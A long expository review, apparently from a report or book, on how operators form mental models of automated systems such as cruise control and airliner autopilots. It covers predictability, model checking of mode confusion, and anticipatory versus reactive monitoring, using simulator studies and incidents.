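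The measure is useful because it records anticipation directly, as a belief that changes where the driver looks. It is weaker on the later drives because people who travel the same road three times may remember where the trouble happened instead of learning what caused it. Memory of the road cannot explain why the correctly informed drivers were cautious the first time they met a problem, so their caution must have come from the description.

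Drivers' models became more accurate in the simulator because the problems they forgot were imaginary. On real roads, drivers also forgot real limits that they had not encountered. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 people who were new to ACC read the owner's manual and then drive one route ten times over two months. Their learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. They tended to forget limits described in the manual that they had not met on the route.

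These measurements over time support Javaux's account, although they come from a different vehicle and few drivers. The drivers had correct information at the start but began to lose part of it within two months, as they became comfortable with the system.

### Whether a fuller model predicts better

The evidence so far suggests that operators do better when they know more about the system. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, whereas their trust in it did not. But some operators do well with very simple rules, including one in Sarter and Woods's study.

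Four pilots immediately said that they would disconnect the autothrottle to abort at 40 knots. Three could explain why. The fourth thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he left it connected. His rule, to disconnect the autothrottle whenever he aborts, works both below and above 64 knots, so he does not need to check his speed. It may guide action better than the full rule, because there is less to remember and less to work out in an emergency. But it does not help him predict what the autothrottle will do, so if he forgot to disconnect it, the movement of the levers would surprise him.

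A fuller model also takes longer to use. Under the full takeoff rule, the pilot has to notice the speed, compare it with 64 knots, and choose between two sequences of actions. Moses and Shamo argue that any realistic account of an operator's knowledge has to limit how many inferences the operator can make at a given moment. Beyond that limit, extra detail in a model may never affect the operator's prediction.

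Experienced pilots sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a mode that is easy to predict. In a study by Sarter and Woods, pilots had to join a course leading away from a radio beacon shortly after takeoff. They could type the course into the flight management computer or use a simpler mode on the mode control panel. Thirteen of the 14 experienced pilots chose the panel, while five of the six new pilots chose the computer. The panel was quicker, and its modes gave pilots only one target to track at a time.

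When they had to descend from 29,000 feet, 11 of the experienced pilots did use the computer. They explained that they had time to program it, and that switching back and forth between modes would make it harder to keep track of which mode was active. In each case, they seem to have chosen the option they could follow most easily.

If simplification is unavoidable, it would help to know which details pilots can safely do without. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) describes an attempt to find the simplest safe model of the Airbus A340's autopilot. Seven Airbus instructors and test pilots considered 268 possible mode transitions and rated how important it was for safety that pilots know each condition for a transition, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). Dropping every condition with an average rating below 2.5 cut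 the rule for engaging both autopilots from nine conditions to five. Pilots would still have to know, for example, that the approach mode must be armed or engaged, but not the limits on pitch and bank.

The experts made their ratings by recalling incidents and imagining difficult cases, and they disagreed widely about some transitions. Crow and colleagues warn that this method can miss rare combinations, such as one that occurred several times on the Airbus A320. The crew are descending steeply in vertical speed mode to get back to their normal approach path. Following Airbus's advice, they have already set the selected altitude above them, at the height they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. They then extend the flaps while the aircraft is still flying faster than the flaps allow. A speed protection replaces vertical speed mode with one that flies the aircraft toward the selected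 altitude, so it starts to climb.

Each step follows a rule, but to foresee the climb the pilot would have to connect a rarely seen protection, the speed limit for the flaps and an unusual altitude setting during the routine task of extending the flaps. Crow and colleagues think it plausible that pilots' models leave out this transition, and propose using software to compare simplified models with the autopilot's actual rules. Airbus later offered airlines a version that stays in vertical speed mode and reduces the rate of descent, so a pilot who didn't know about the old transition would no longer be wrong about the direction of flight.

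Moses and Shamo require operators' knowledge to be sound and adequate, but not complete. Knowledge is sound if the operator's inferences from it are true, and adequate if the operator can tell when the system is behaving outside its specification. The rule "The altitude hold switch makes the aircraft level off" is not sound, because it is false on the glideslope. "Except on the glideslope, the switch makes the aircraft level off" is almost as short and avoids that error. A pilot who knows only this second rule still does not know how to level off during the final approach, but does know to find out before having to do it.

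## Predictability: when a system's next action can be known

An operator can have a complete and correct mental model of a system and still be unable to tell what it will do next. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, illustrate this with an incident from Degani's own driving.

On a rainy night, in slow traffic, Degani set his cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control without switching it off, and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and nothing in the car showed that it was. He lifted his foot to slow down on the ramp. The cruise control took over again just below 40 mph, and the jolt made him lose control as the car sped into an empty intersection.

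Once cruise control is on, its switches look the same whether or not the driver has set a speed. If no speed is set, the car keeps slowing when the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator. If the driver set 40 mph and then accelerated past it, the car slows to 40 and stays there. Even a driver who knows every rule can't predict which will happen without remembering whether they set a speed.

Such a driver lacks a way to keep track of the system's current state, and Andre and Degani argue that the display alone should provide it. This is a demanding standard, since a driver who remembered pressing the button would have predicted correctly, but it seems reasonable for a state that can last ten miles without any sign of it.

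Predictability is how well a particular operator can tell, from the information available, what the system will do next. It depends on the machine, the interface and the operator together, and a change to any of them could have prevented Degani's surprise. The cruise control could have cancelled itself after a long override, a lamp could have shown that a speed was set, or Degani could have remembered that it was.

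In Moses and Shamo's formal treatment, an operator can distinguish two situations only if the available information differs between them. Their example is a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver knows only that the fluid has not yet fallen to the critical level, and cannot tell whether it is leaking. If the light might be broken, the driver cannot be sure of the level either. An operator can therefore predict the system's next action only when every situation that fits the available information leads to the same action.

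### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

A computer can check for mismatches between a machine and its operator's mental model before anyone drives or flies the system. An analyst describes the machine as a finite state machine, which is a list of states and events with rules for which state follows each event. The analyst describes the operator's mental model in the same form, usually with fewer states, and runs both on the same events. Any sequence of events after which the two no longer match is a potential surprise.

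Degani and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, worked out what should count as a disagreement. Their paper *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* starts from the fact that every interface leaves out most of what the machine does. The operator needs to track only the differences that matter for the task, so the analyst sorts the machine's states into classes. The operator must always be able to tell which class the machine is in and which it is about to enter.

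Their example is a simplified vehicle transmission with three gears: low, medium and high. The driver changes gear by pushing a lever up or down. Within each gear, the transmission shifts by itself between torque settings, three in low, two in medium and three in high. The driver has to keep track of the gear but not the torque setting.

If the display shows only the gear, the driver knows the current gear and can predict the result of every push of the lever except a push up from low. That push leads to medium from two of the torque settings and to high from the third, so the driver can't predict which gear will follow without knowing the torque setting.

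Heymann and Degani propose another display that splits low gear in two, separating the settings that lead to medium from the one that leads to high. It can show the two settings that lead to medium as one, because the lever does the same thing in both. Heymann and Degani want an interface to be succinct as well as correct, with as few states and events for the operator to follow as the task allows.

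They also state the condition for a correct model mathematically. Let *s* be a sequence of events in the machine, and let Π(*s*) be what the operator observes of it after the interface has hidden some events and grouped others under one label. If the operator observes a sequence *t*, the machine could have gone through any *s* for which Π(*s*) = *t*. All the states that these sequences could lead to must belong to the same class, and the operator's model must indicate that class.

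To test the condition, the analyst pairs each state of the machine with the state that the operator's model would be in at the same moment. Heymann and Degani distinguish two kinds of mismatch:

- In an error state, the operator's model indicates the wrong class. A 737 pilot who thinks the aircraft is in level change mode when it is in vertical speed mode is in this position.
- In a blocking state, the machine can make a transition that the interface shows but the operator's model does not contain. A pilot who has never heard of the reversion to level change mode may see the label change and have no rule that accounts for it.

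The interface and the model are correct if no sequence of events leads to an error state or a blocking state. Error states are probably harder for an operator to discover, because in a blocking state the operator sees an event that makes no sense.

### The climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), computer scientist John Rushby tried this kind of search on an autopilot. He took his case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer reported the case as one of five in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude.

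The autopilot's modes determine how the aircraft climbs, for example at a chosen vertical speed or airspeed. Whether it stops climbing depends on a separate setting, altitude capture. If this is armed, the aircraft levels off much as the 737 does, going through a capture mode into altitude hold. Otherwise, it keeps climbing. The autopilot also disarms altitude capture when it enters capture mode, but this usually makes no difference because capture mode completes the level-off.

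The crew were flying level at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared them to 5,000. The captain set the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, and began to climb at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he selected the airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered capture mode, and a tenth of a second after that, he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This switched the autopilot from capture mode back to vertical speed mode, with altitude capture no longer armed. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft climbed past its assigned altitude. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

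The captain's explanation was wrong, because altitude capture had armed and he had cancelled the level-off himself. The only sign that the aircraft had become vulnerable was the label "ALT" disappearing from one window of the annunciator. Nobody could have read and understood that in a tenth of a second. To avoid the mistake, he would have needed to know that capture mode was about to begin and what the wheel would do once it did.

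Rushby described a simple model that a pilot might hold. In this model, the autopilot's mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and altitude capture controls whether it stops climbing. Once armed, altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot disarms it. The model leaves out capture mode, which even a pilot who knows about it might regard as a detail of how the aircraft levels off.

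He then reduced the autopilot to two variables, its current mode and whether altitude capture is armed. The pilot can cause four of the six events by selecting vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or by pressing the altitude capture button. The other two occur when the aircraft nears the selected altitude and when it reaches it. The pilot's model has one variable, whether the pilot believes the aircraft is set to stop at the selected altitude. This belief is right if altitude capture is armed or the autopilot is already in capture mode.

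Rushby used Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a program that tries the events in every possible order until it finds a disagreement or runs out of new states. Programs of this kind are loosely called model checkers. It took 0.24 seconds to find this sequence:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Altitude capture | Is the aircraft set to stop? | Does the pilot think so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Not armed | No | No |
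| Pilot presses the altitude capture button | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Capture | Not armed | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Not armed | **No** | **Yes** |

This is essentially what happened in the simulator. Palmer and the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson had already found the same problem by manually examining a formal description of the autopilot. They proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude and altitude hold engages. Turning the vertical speed wheel near 5,000 feet would then change how the aircraft approached the selected altitude, but it would still level off there.

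When Rushby made this change and ran the search again, the original surprise was gone but a new one appeared. If the pilot armed altitude capture and then selected altitude hold partway up, the autopilot now disarmed altitude capture, whereas in the pilot's model it stayed armed. Leveson and Palmer's proposal had the same side effect, which they had not reported. Rushby decided that altitude hold should suspend altitude capture without cancelling it.

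The next search found that if the pilot pressed the altitude capture button again during capture mode, altitude capture disarmed but the aircraft kept levelling off. Rushby disabled the button in that mode. Murφ then found no disagreement in any of the seven states the system could reach. It tried 41 of the 42 combinations of six events and seven states, leaving out only the disabled button press.

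Rushby also tested a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether altitude capture is armed. Without help from the display, this pilot's model went wrong in many ways. Rushby then added a light that was on whenever altitude capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot would check it before every action. With the light, no action by the pilot led to a disagreement. A similar light would have let Degani know the state of his cruise control without having to remember it.

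Rushby does not claim that his description matches the real MD-88 autopilot, so the results apply only to the design he described. Leveson and Palmer warned that the repair might make the autopilot switch rapidly back and forth between modes, and that preventing this might require extra logic.

### Whose model, and how many states

The method needs a description of the operator's mental model, which nobody can observe directly. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, consider people considerably harder to model than machines, because engineers design the machines. Mental models can also differ between operators, as they did among the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study.

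Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, argues that the analyst does not need any particular operator's mental model. He holds that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible model could represent them accurately. If a simple model based on the manual and the displays fails, the analyst has good reason to change the design, whatever individual pilots believe. Rushby and his colleagues had analysed autopilots of the MD-88, the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737 in this way. In each case they used a plausible model to find the sequence behind surprises that pilots had reported, and the cause was a transition that the interface did not show.

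This method is good at finding flaws in a design but weaker at showing that a design has none. The researchers already knew about the surprises in all three autopilots, so these analyses don't show how many unknown problems the method would miss. It can also miss problems if the analyst assumes the pilot knows too much. When Rushby disabled the button during capture mode, he wrote the rule so that pressing it changed neither the autopilot nor the pilot's model, which in effect assumes the pilot knows the button does nothing. A pilot who didn't know this could press it, expect the aircraft to keep climbing, and be surprised when it levelled off.

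To make the models more realistic, Rushby proposes using Javaux's account of how experience simplifies pilots' rules. The analyst would first check the model that pilots learn in training, then shorten it as Javaux describes and check it again, changing the design if either version fails. These checks would still miss inert knowledge, which pilots have but fail to use when they need it. For example, they would have found no error in what Sarter and Woods's three pilots knew about the autothrottle but forgot to apply.

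Another objection is that real systems have too many states to search. Each additional on-off setting can double the number of states, so thirty independent settings give more than a billion combinations. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013), in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, acknowledge that formal verification does not scale as well as simulation, although it is improving.

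The usual remedy is to leave out detail. Rushby's model of an autopilot has no numerical altitude, only events for nearing the selected altitude and reaching it. He also left out the physical constraints on their order, so the search included impossible flights in which the aircraft reaches the altitude before nearing it. Including impossible sequences can produce false alarms in this kind of check, but it does not make the check miss a real disagreement. The analyst can investigate each alarm and add detail where necessary.

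Rushby reported that searches of tens of millions of states were already routine in other fields, such as hardware design. He argued that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than testing part of the real system. But his own example had only 7 to 14 states, depending on the version, and he had not yet tried the approach on a more realistic one. Simulator trials are still necessary because they can reveal problems with attention and workload that his models leave out.

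### Determinism, reliability and observability

A system is deterministic if the same event in the same state always leads to the same next state. Degani's cruise control was deterministic, but Andre and Degani call the combination of car and driver non-deterministic because the driver faces two possible outcomes and has no information to tell which will occur. A system can be predictable without being fully deterministic. If an automated car always brakes for a stopped lorry but the moment it starts braking varies by a few tenths of a second, the driver can still predict everything that matters for supervising it.

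A reliable system does what its designers built it to do. The MD-88 autopilot did that as the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, so a more reliable one would have surprised the captain in the same way. An unreliable system can be predictable. If a car's lane centring loses the markings on the same worn stretch of road every morning, a driver who commutes on that road knows when to steer.

Observability is the degree to which the interface shows what the system is doing and is about to do. It contributes to predictability but does not guarantee it. When the label "ALT" disappears, a pilot learns something only if they notice the blank window and know what the vertical speed wheel will now do. An operator with a good mental model of the system can also manage with less on the display. On the transmission that shows only the gear, for example, a driver can predict what a push down from high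 will do without knowing the torque setting.

### Predictable and legible motion

Robotics researchers also distinguish predictability from legibility. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer work out the robot's goal from its movement.

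Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up one of two cups that stand side by side. Someone who knows it is going for the left cup would expect it to reach straight there. But straight reaches for the two cups look much the same at first, so someone who doesn't know the goal has to wait. If the arm swings out to the left, its goal is clear sooner, though someone who already knew the goal might wonder why it took that path. Dragan and colleagues modelled both inferences mathematically, from goal to movement and from movement to goal, assuming that observers expect a robot to move efficiently towards its goal. Their experiments supported the models' implication that predictability (moving as expected for a known goal) and legibility (making the goal clear early) can conflict.

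A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, put a limit on how far a movement could depart from what people expect, and tested the resulting motions on novice users. Exaggeration made the robot's goal easier to recognise within that limit, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal.

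Operators often set the goal themselves, so they mainly need predictability. A driver who has asked for a lane change wants the car to make it in the usual way, while the driver behind, who doesn't know about the request, needs to recognise the lane change early. But operators need legibility when the automation changes its own goal. In the A320 case that Crow and colleagues describe, a pilot who sees the nose rise during a descent has to infer from this that the aircraft is now heading for a selected altitude above it.

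### Predictability against accuracy

A system that follows a simple rule may be easier to predict but do its job less well. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, tested this trade-off by varying the two properties separately. They added a toolbar of eight buttons to Microsoft Word. The buttons changed as people worked, offering shortcuts to functions otherwise found in menus.

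The 23 participants saw a picture of a button and had to find and click it, either in its usual menu or on the extra toolbar if it was there. They did this 60 times in each of four conditions. In the predictable conditions, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable ones, its contents changed at random to represent the worst case of an algorithm that users cannot understand. Gajos and colleagues set the toolbar's accuracy, the share of the time it contained the needed button, at 50% or 70% by fixing the order of the buttons in advance.

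| | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Recently used, 50% accurate | Recently used, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the task (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| "Predictable" (rating out of 7) | 2.41 | 3.00 | 3.82 | 4.43 |
| "I knew when the extra toolbar would have what I needed" | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
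| "In control" | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| "Frustrating" | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |

Raising the accuracy saved people about 20 seconds on a task of just over three minutes, and they used the toolbar more when it could help them. Predictability had no significant effect on either measure, but it made people feel more in control and better able to tell when the toolbar would be useful. People were faster with the random toolbar at 70% accuracy than with the predictable one at 50%, and they found it more useful and less frustrating. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use of the toolbar.

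The ratings also show that a simple rule can do little to help users predict a system. Most participants correctly described the rule after the predictable conditions, but even at 70% accuracy, their average rating for knowing when the toolbar would have what they needed was only 4.24 out of 7. To use the rule, they had to remember the last eight different buttons they had clicked, so they had trouble keeping track of the toolbar's state.

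Eye-tracking data from sixteen participants who did extra tasks give some evidence of anticipation. If people had checked the toolbar without knowing what it held, they would have failed to find the button about 40% of the time, averaged over the two accuracy levels. They failed 41% of the time with the random toolbar and 34% with the predictable one, so some of them were apparently predicting when the toolbar would contain the button they needed. Gajos and colleagues caution that the sample was small.

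On this evidence, designers should not assume that a predictable system is always better. But users who guessed wrong about the toolbar only had to glance at it and then go to the usual menu, while the captain's wrong guess about his autopilot took the aircraft 500 feet above its assigned altitude. The toolbar users also never had to catch harmful actions by the system, which is the main reason for having a supervisor. For an operator who does, an accurate but inscrutable system may be worse than a less accurate but more predictable one, because its remaining errors are harder to predict.

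Gajos and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy cannot fully make up for lost predictability, or the reverse, because the two affect different aspects of users' satisfaction. Designers don't always have to choose between them. Rushby's change to altitude capture made the autopilot easier to predict, and it could still level off by itself. The captain would have stopped at 5,000 feet without learning anything new.

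## Anticipatory supervision and reactive monitoring compared

Operators can choose how to watch the automation they supervise. In reactive monitoring, the operator watches for a deviation or an alarm and then responds. In anticipatory supervision, the operator predicts the system's next actions, checks that each one happens when expected, and has a response ready in case one doesn't.

Most operators both predict what the automation will do and react to problems once they appear. Nobody can predict the moment when a sensor will fail, so operators will always have to react to some problems. The dispute is over whether operators who predict the automation's actions catch more of the other problems, and catch them sooner, than operators who wait for problems to appear.

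The case for predicting has four premises:

1. Recognising a problem, deciding what to do and doing it must all fit into the time available, and an operator who waits for a deviation spends part of that time waiting.
2. Attention is scarce, and a prediction says where and when to look.
3. A missing action shows only to someone who expected the action.
4. People detect rare failures poorly when they merely watch.

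### A descent that did not begin

The crew of a Boeing 737-300 had entered their planned cruise altitude of 31,000 feet in the flight management computer. Air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead, and they did so without changing the figure in the computer. They had engaged the autopilot, the autothrottle and the vertical navigation mode. When the aircraft later reached the top of descent, the point where the computer should start it down towards the destination, it stayed at 29,000 feet.

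By the time the pilots worked out that the old cruise altitude was to blame, they were past the top of descent and the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190, presumably because the engines had reduced thrust for a descent while the autopilot held the altitude. When the pilots began the descent, the aircraft dropped at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path. The rapid descent set off an alert at air traffic control, and the airspeed rose to the maximum limit. The account comes from Sarter and Woods's survey of pilots' surprises, in which nine reports described a descent that failed to start.

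Suppose an aircraft covers 7 nautical miles a minute and its planned path descends 318 feet per mile, an angle of about three degrees. The path drops 7 × 318, or roughly 2,230 feet, every minute. If a delay of this kind keeps the aircraft level, each minute puts it about 2,230 feet further above the path.

| Delay in starting down | Distance flown level (nautical miles) | Height above the path (feet) | Descent rate needed to rejoin the path within five minutes (feet per minute) |
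|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2,230 |
| 10 seconds | 1.2 | 370 | 2,300 |
| 30 seconds | 3.5 | 1,110 | 2,450 |
| 1 minute | 7 | 2,230 | 2,670 |
| 2 minutes | 14 | 4,450 | 3,120 |

A ten-second delay hardly matters, but after a two-minute delay the aircraft is about 4,450 feet too high and for the next five minutes has to descend 40% faster than planned. These figures assume a constant speed. An aircraft that slows down in level flight, as the 737 did, ends up somewhat closer to the path but loses airspeed it needs.

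### Where the time goes

Let *T* be the time from the moment the automation goes wrong to the last moment when a correction still works. For a crew who wait for a deviation, five things have to happen within *T*. The deviation grows large enough to see (*s*), somebody notices it (*n*), the crew explain it (*e*), they choose a response (*c*), and they act and the aircraft responds (*a*). They succeed only if

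*s* + *n* + *e* + *c* + *a* ≤ *T*.

A crew who expect the descent at a particular point can look for it there, which cuts *s* and *n* to a few seconds. Agreeing beforehand what to do if it doesn't begin reduces *c* to almost nothing. They can probably postpone *e* as well. The 737 pilots seem to have spent much of their delay finding out why the aircraft was still level, but they didn't need to know that to descend. With a clearance from the controller, they could have started down in a simpler mode, such as vertical speed, and looked for the faulty entry afterwards.

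Reactive monitoring relies heavily on alarms, and alarms do not cover everything. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a NASA report by Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), describes the 2010 crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 409. The aircraft slowed and pitched up, and the crew seemed unaware of it for 27 seconds, until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, came on. In many accidents in which pilots lost control, Mumaw and colleagues found that the aircraft either had no alert for a basic hazard, such as low airspeed, or had one that failed to get the pilots' attention, typically because it made no sound.

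Prediction can lengthen *T* by finding the problem before it has any effect. If one of the 737 pilots had asked, on levelling off at 29,000 feet, how the change would affect the descent, the crew could have corrected the entry with a few keystrokes at any time before the top of descent. Prediction doesn't shorten *a*, so foreseeing the impact in the last ten seconds could not have saved the Bangalore crew.

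Pilots can gain time in the same way by predicting the traffic around them. In an example from Mumaw and colleagues, a crew nearing the top of descent hears controllers telling one arriving flight after another to slow down. The crew's plan includes a steep descent with the engines at idle, during which it would be hard to slow down and still get low enough by the next altitude restriction, so they ask to start down early. Their instruments show no deviation at that moment, so a crew waiting for one would have had no reason to ask.

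### Noticing that nothing has happened

When the 737 reached the top of descent, its altimeter still showed 29,000 feet, as it had since the level-off. A pilot watching for a change would take the steady reading as a sign that all was well, because only a pilot who expected the altitude to start falling at about that point would see it as a sign of trouble.

The premise is too strong as it stands, because a missing action eventually has visible effects. The 737 lost 90 knots, and even a crew with no expectations about the descent would presumably have noticed that at some point. Someone who expected the action can notice its absence at once, while others have to wait for its consequences. Those consequences can also mislead, since a crew could attribute a falling airspeed to an engine problem at least as readily as to an out-of-date number in the computer.

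The expectation can be quite crude. Mumaw and colleagues mention pilots' three-to-one rule, which allows three miles for every thousand feet of descent. By this rule, an aircraft that has to lose 20,000 feet should start down about 60 miles out. If it is still level at 50, the pilot can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about vertical navigation. This is useful because a descent can fail to start for several reasons. Sarter and Woods describe another one on the same aircraft, in which the pilots forget to select a lower altitude on the mode control panel. The selected altitude limits the descent as a protection, so the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude whatever the computer has planned. A pilot using the three-to-one rule would notice either failure, but one who also knows the causes can check both entries during the cruise and prevent it.

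### Twenty pilots in the wrong mode

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment in which a team from NASA, Boeing and the University of Illinois deliberately set up a similar failure. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter acting as the second pilot. The team planted events including a late change of runway, false labels on the mode annunciator and a loss of the glideslope signal. They recorded each pilot's eye movements and afterwards tested their knowledge of the automation.

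In one event, the team put the aircraft into a vertical navigation mode called VNAV ALT during cruise. In this mode, the aircraft stays level at the top of descent; it must be in VNAV PTH to descend as planned. The annunciator label was correct and clearly visible, so a pilot who read it and knew what it meant could predict the missed descent and prevent it.

Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the top of descent. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong label and did nothing about it. The remaining seven apparently never looked. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend expressed surprise.

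The pilots' surprise suggests that they had anticipated a descent. But they expected it because the flight plan called for it, and had not derived it from the mode the aircraft was in. A pilot with that kind of expectation notices the failure when the descent is due. To notice it earlier, the pilot has to ask what the current mode will do at the next point in the plan.

Across the whole flight, the pilots looked far more at basic readings such as airspeed and altitude than at the labels showing what the automation was set to do. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or missed automatic mode changes. Deviations eventually appear in the basic readings, so the pilots seem to have been watching for deviations more than predicting them, although any pilot has to monitor airspeed.

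### Where and when to look

On an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot also talks to air traffic control, the airline and the cabin crew, runs checklists, reports progress, updates the flight management computer and deals with alerts. At busy moments this can leave no attention for the flight path. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US body, analysed 18 accidents and incidents in which crews had lost track of the aircraft's speed, energy or attitude. In every one, according to Mumaw and Billman, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand. The team selected cases in which awareness had failed, and crews also look away on many flights that end normally, so the analysis doesn't show how dangerous it is to look away.

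In 2009, the pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 were working through the landing checklist on the approach to Amsterdam when two speedbrake indications contradicted each other, one showing "armed" and the other "do not arm". While they tried to make sense of this, the airspeed fell below its target until the stick shaker came on. A crew that had worked out in advance when the speed should stop falling would have had a reason to look up from the checklist at that point, though the contradictory lights might still have kept them from doing so.

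Mumaw and colleagues treat monitoring as a cycle based on predictions. The pilot has a question, such as whether the aircraft will level off, and uses their understanding of the situation to predict the answer and choose which display to check. The pilot moves on if the reading matches the prediction, and otherwise has to work out why it doesn't and whether to act. Pilots also use predictions to set trigger points, such as the last place on the present track from which the aircraft can still descend in time to meet a restriction ahead. A pilot who has worked out that place can attend to something else until shortly before it.

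Aviation now has a fairly standard view of monitoring as comparison against expectations. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a report for the FAA (Sarter, 2024), adopts the British Civil Aviation Authority's definition of monitoring, which includes "a cognitive comparison against the expected values, modes, and procedures". The main alternative is to teach pilots a scan, which is a fixed order for looking at the instruments. Researchers have found a few recognisable scans of the basic instruments when pilots fly an approach by hand, but Mumaw and colleagues found no study that had identified a meaningful one for the whole flight deck. Studies also find that the monitoring pilot divides attention among the displays much as the flying pilot does. The two would catch more if they agreed on what each would check.

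*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, a 2000 field study of control-room operators at two nuclear plants, found that the difficulty is in picking out the changes and indications worth following from the constant stream a working plant produces, rather than in spotting a faint abnormal sign on an otherwise quiet panel. To do this, the operators made important information stand out, reduced meaningless change, created new information, and used the interface to reduce how much they had to remember and work out themselves.

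An operator filling a tank might, for instance, lower an alarm's threshold so that the alarm sounds when the level nears the point where the pump should stop. Alarms are a tool for reactive monitoring, but this one signals an event the operator has predicted and saves the operator from watching the level. Operators at both plants used such strategies even though their control rooms had different interfaces, which suggests that the strategies meet a need in the work itself. Field observation cannot show how many problems the strategies prevented.

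### Vigilance and complacency

Vigilance is the ability to sustain attention over a long watch. In experiments, it declines, sometimes within 15 minutes, even without interruptions or distractions. Keeping watch is also stressful and demanding, although the person appears to be doing very little. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that urging pilots to stay vigilant will not work.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several flight-like tasks at once, with automation handling one of them. People were worse at detecting the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They detected failures efficiently when supervising the automation was their only task.

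The people who merely watched detected failures well, which does not fit the premise that merely watching makes people detect them poorly. Those who did badly had other work to do and an automated system whose steady performance gave them little reason to check it. The experiment is also hard to reconcile with vigilance research, possibly because vigilance experiments often use faint, brief signals. Complacency is probably the more relevant finding for airline pilots and control-room operators, who nearly always have other work. A more accurate premise is that people who have other things to do neglect a system that seldom fails.

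Anticipatory supervision might help because it replaces open-ended monitoring with short checks at known times. There is some indirect evidence for this. Pilots' minds wander during flights, but a study by Casner and Schooler, cited in both of Mumaw's later papers, suggests that pilots may be able to suppress this when they anticipate a short, important period of monitoring. Predicting what the automation will do can help them know when that period will come.

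Scheduled checks catch only failures that affect a scheduled event. No approach plan could have included a time for the radio altimeter fault on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. But a scheduled check could have caught the fault's effect on airspeed, because the crew knew what speed they wanted and roughly when.

### Experiments and correlations

Comparing the two approaches requires evidence that prediction makes people better supervisors, but much of the existing evidence shows only a correlation. The clearest experiments are on tracking. Because the experimenter controls whether the target moves regularly, these experiments establish that regularity shortens the lag, but the task lasts fractions of a second and the person is steering, not supervising. Beggiato and Krems's experiment with cruise control came closer to supervision. The early caution of their correctly informed drivers is evidence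 that knowing the system redirects attention at the right moments, though it does not show that these drivers avoided more accidents.

In the 747-400 study, every pilot met the same planted events, so the results show how often pilots caught them. The team did not assign some pilots to predict and others to wait. The four who corrected the mode may have predicted the missed descent, or they may have had a habit of checking for VNAV PTH before descending.

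Research on expertise is correlational almost by definition. In comparisons of novices and experts across several kinds of dynamic work, experts are consistently better at anticipating and at drawing inferences, and they think about the process more in terms of what its parts are for. Any of these differences could explain why experts perform better, as could factors that such comparisons often leave out, such as confidence. The same studies' results conflict on whether experts' deeper knowledge improves their performance.

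Causation could also run the other way, with skill at reading instruments making anticipation possible. Some eye-tracking studies suggest that skilled pilots need shorter glances to read an instrument, which would leave them more attention for thinking ahead. Telling a novice to anticipate would then add to their workload without freeing any attention for it.

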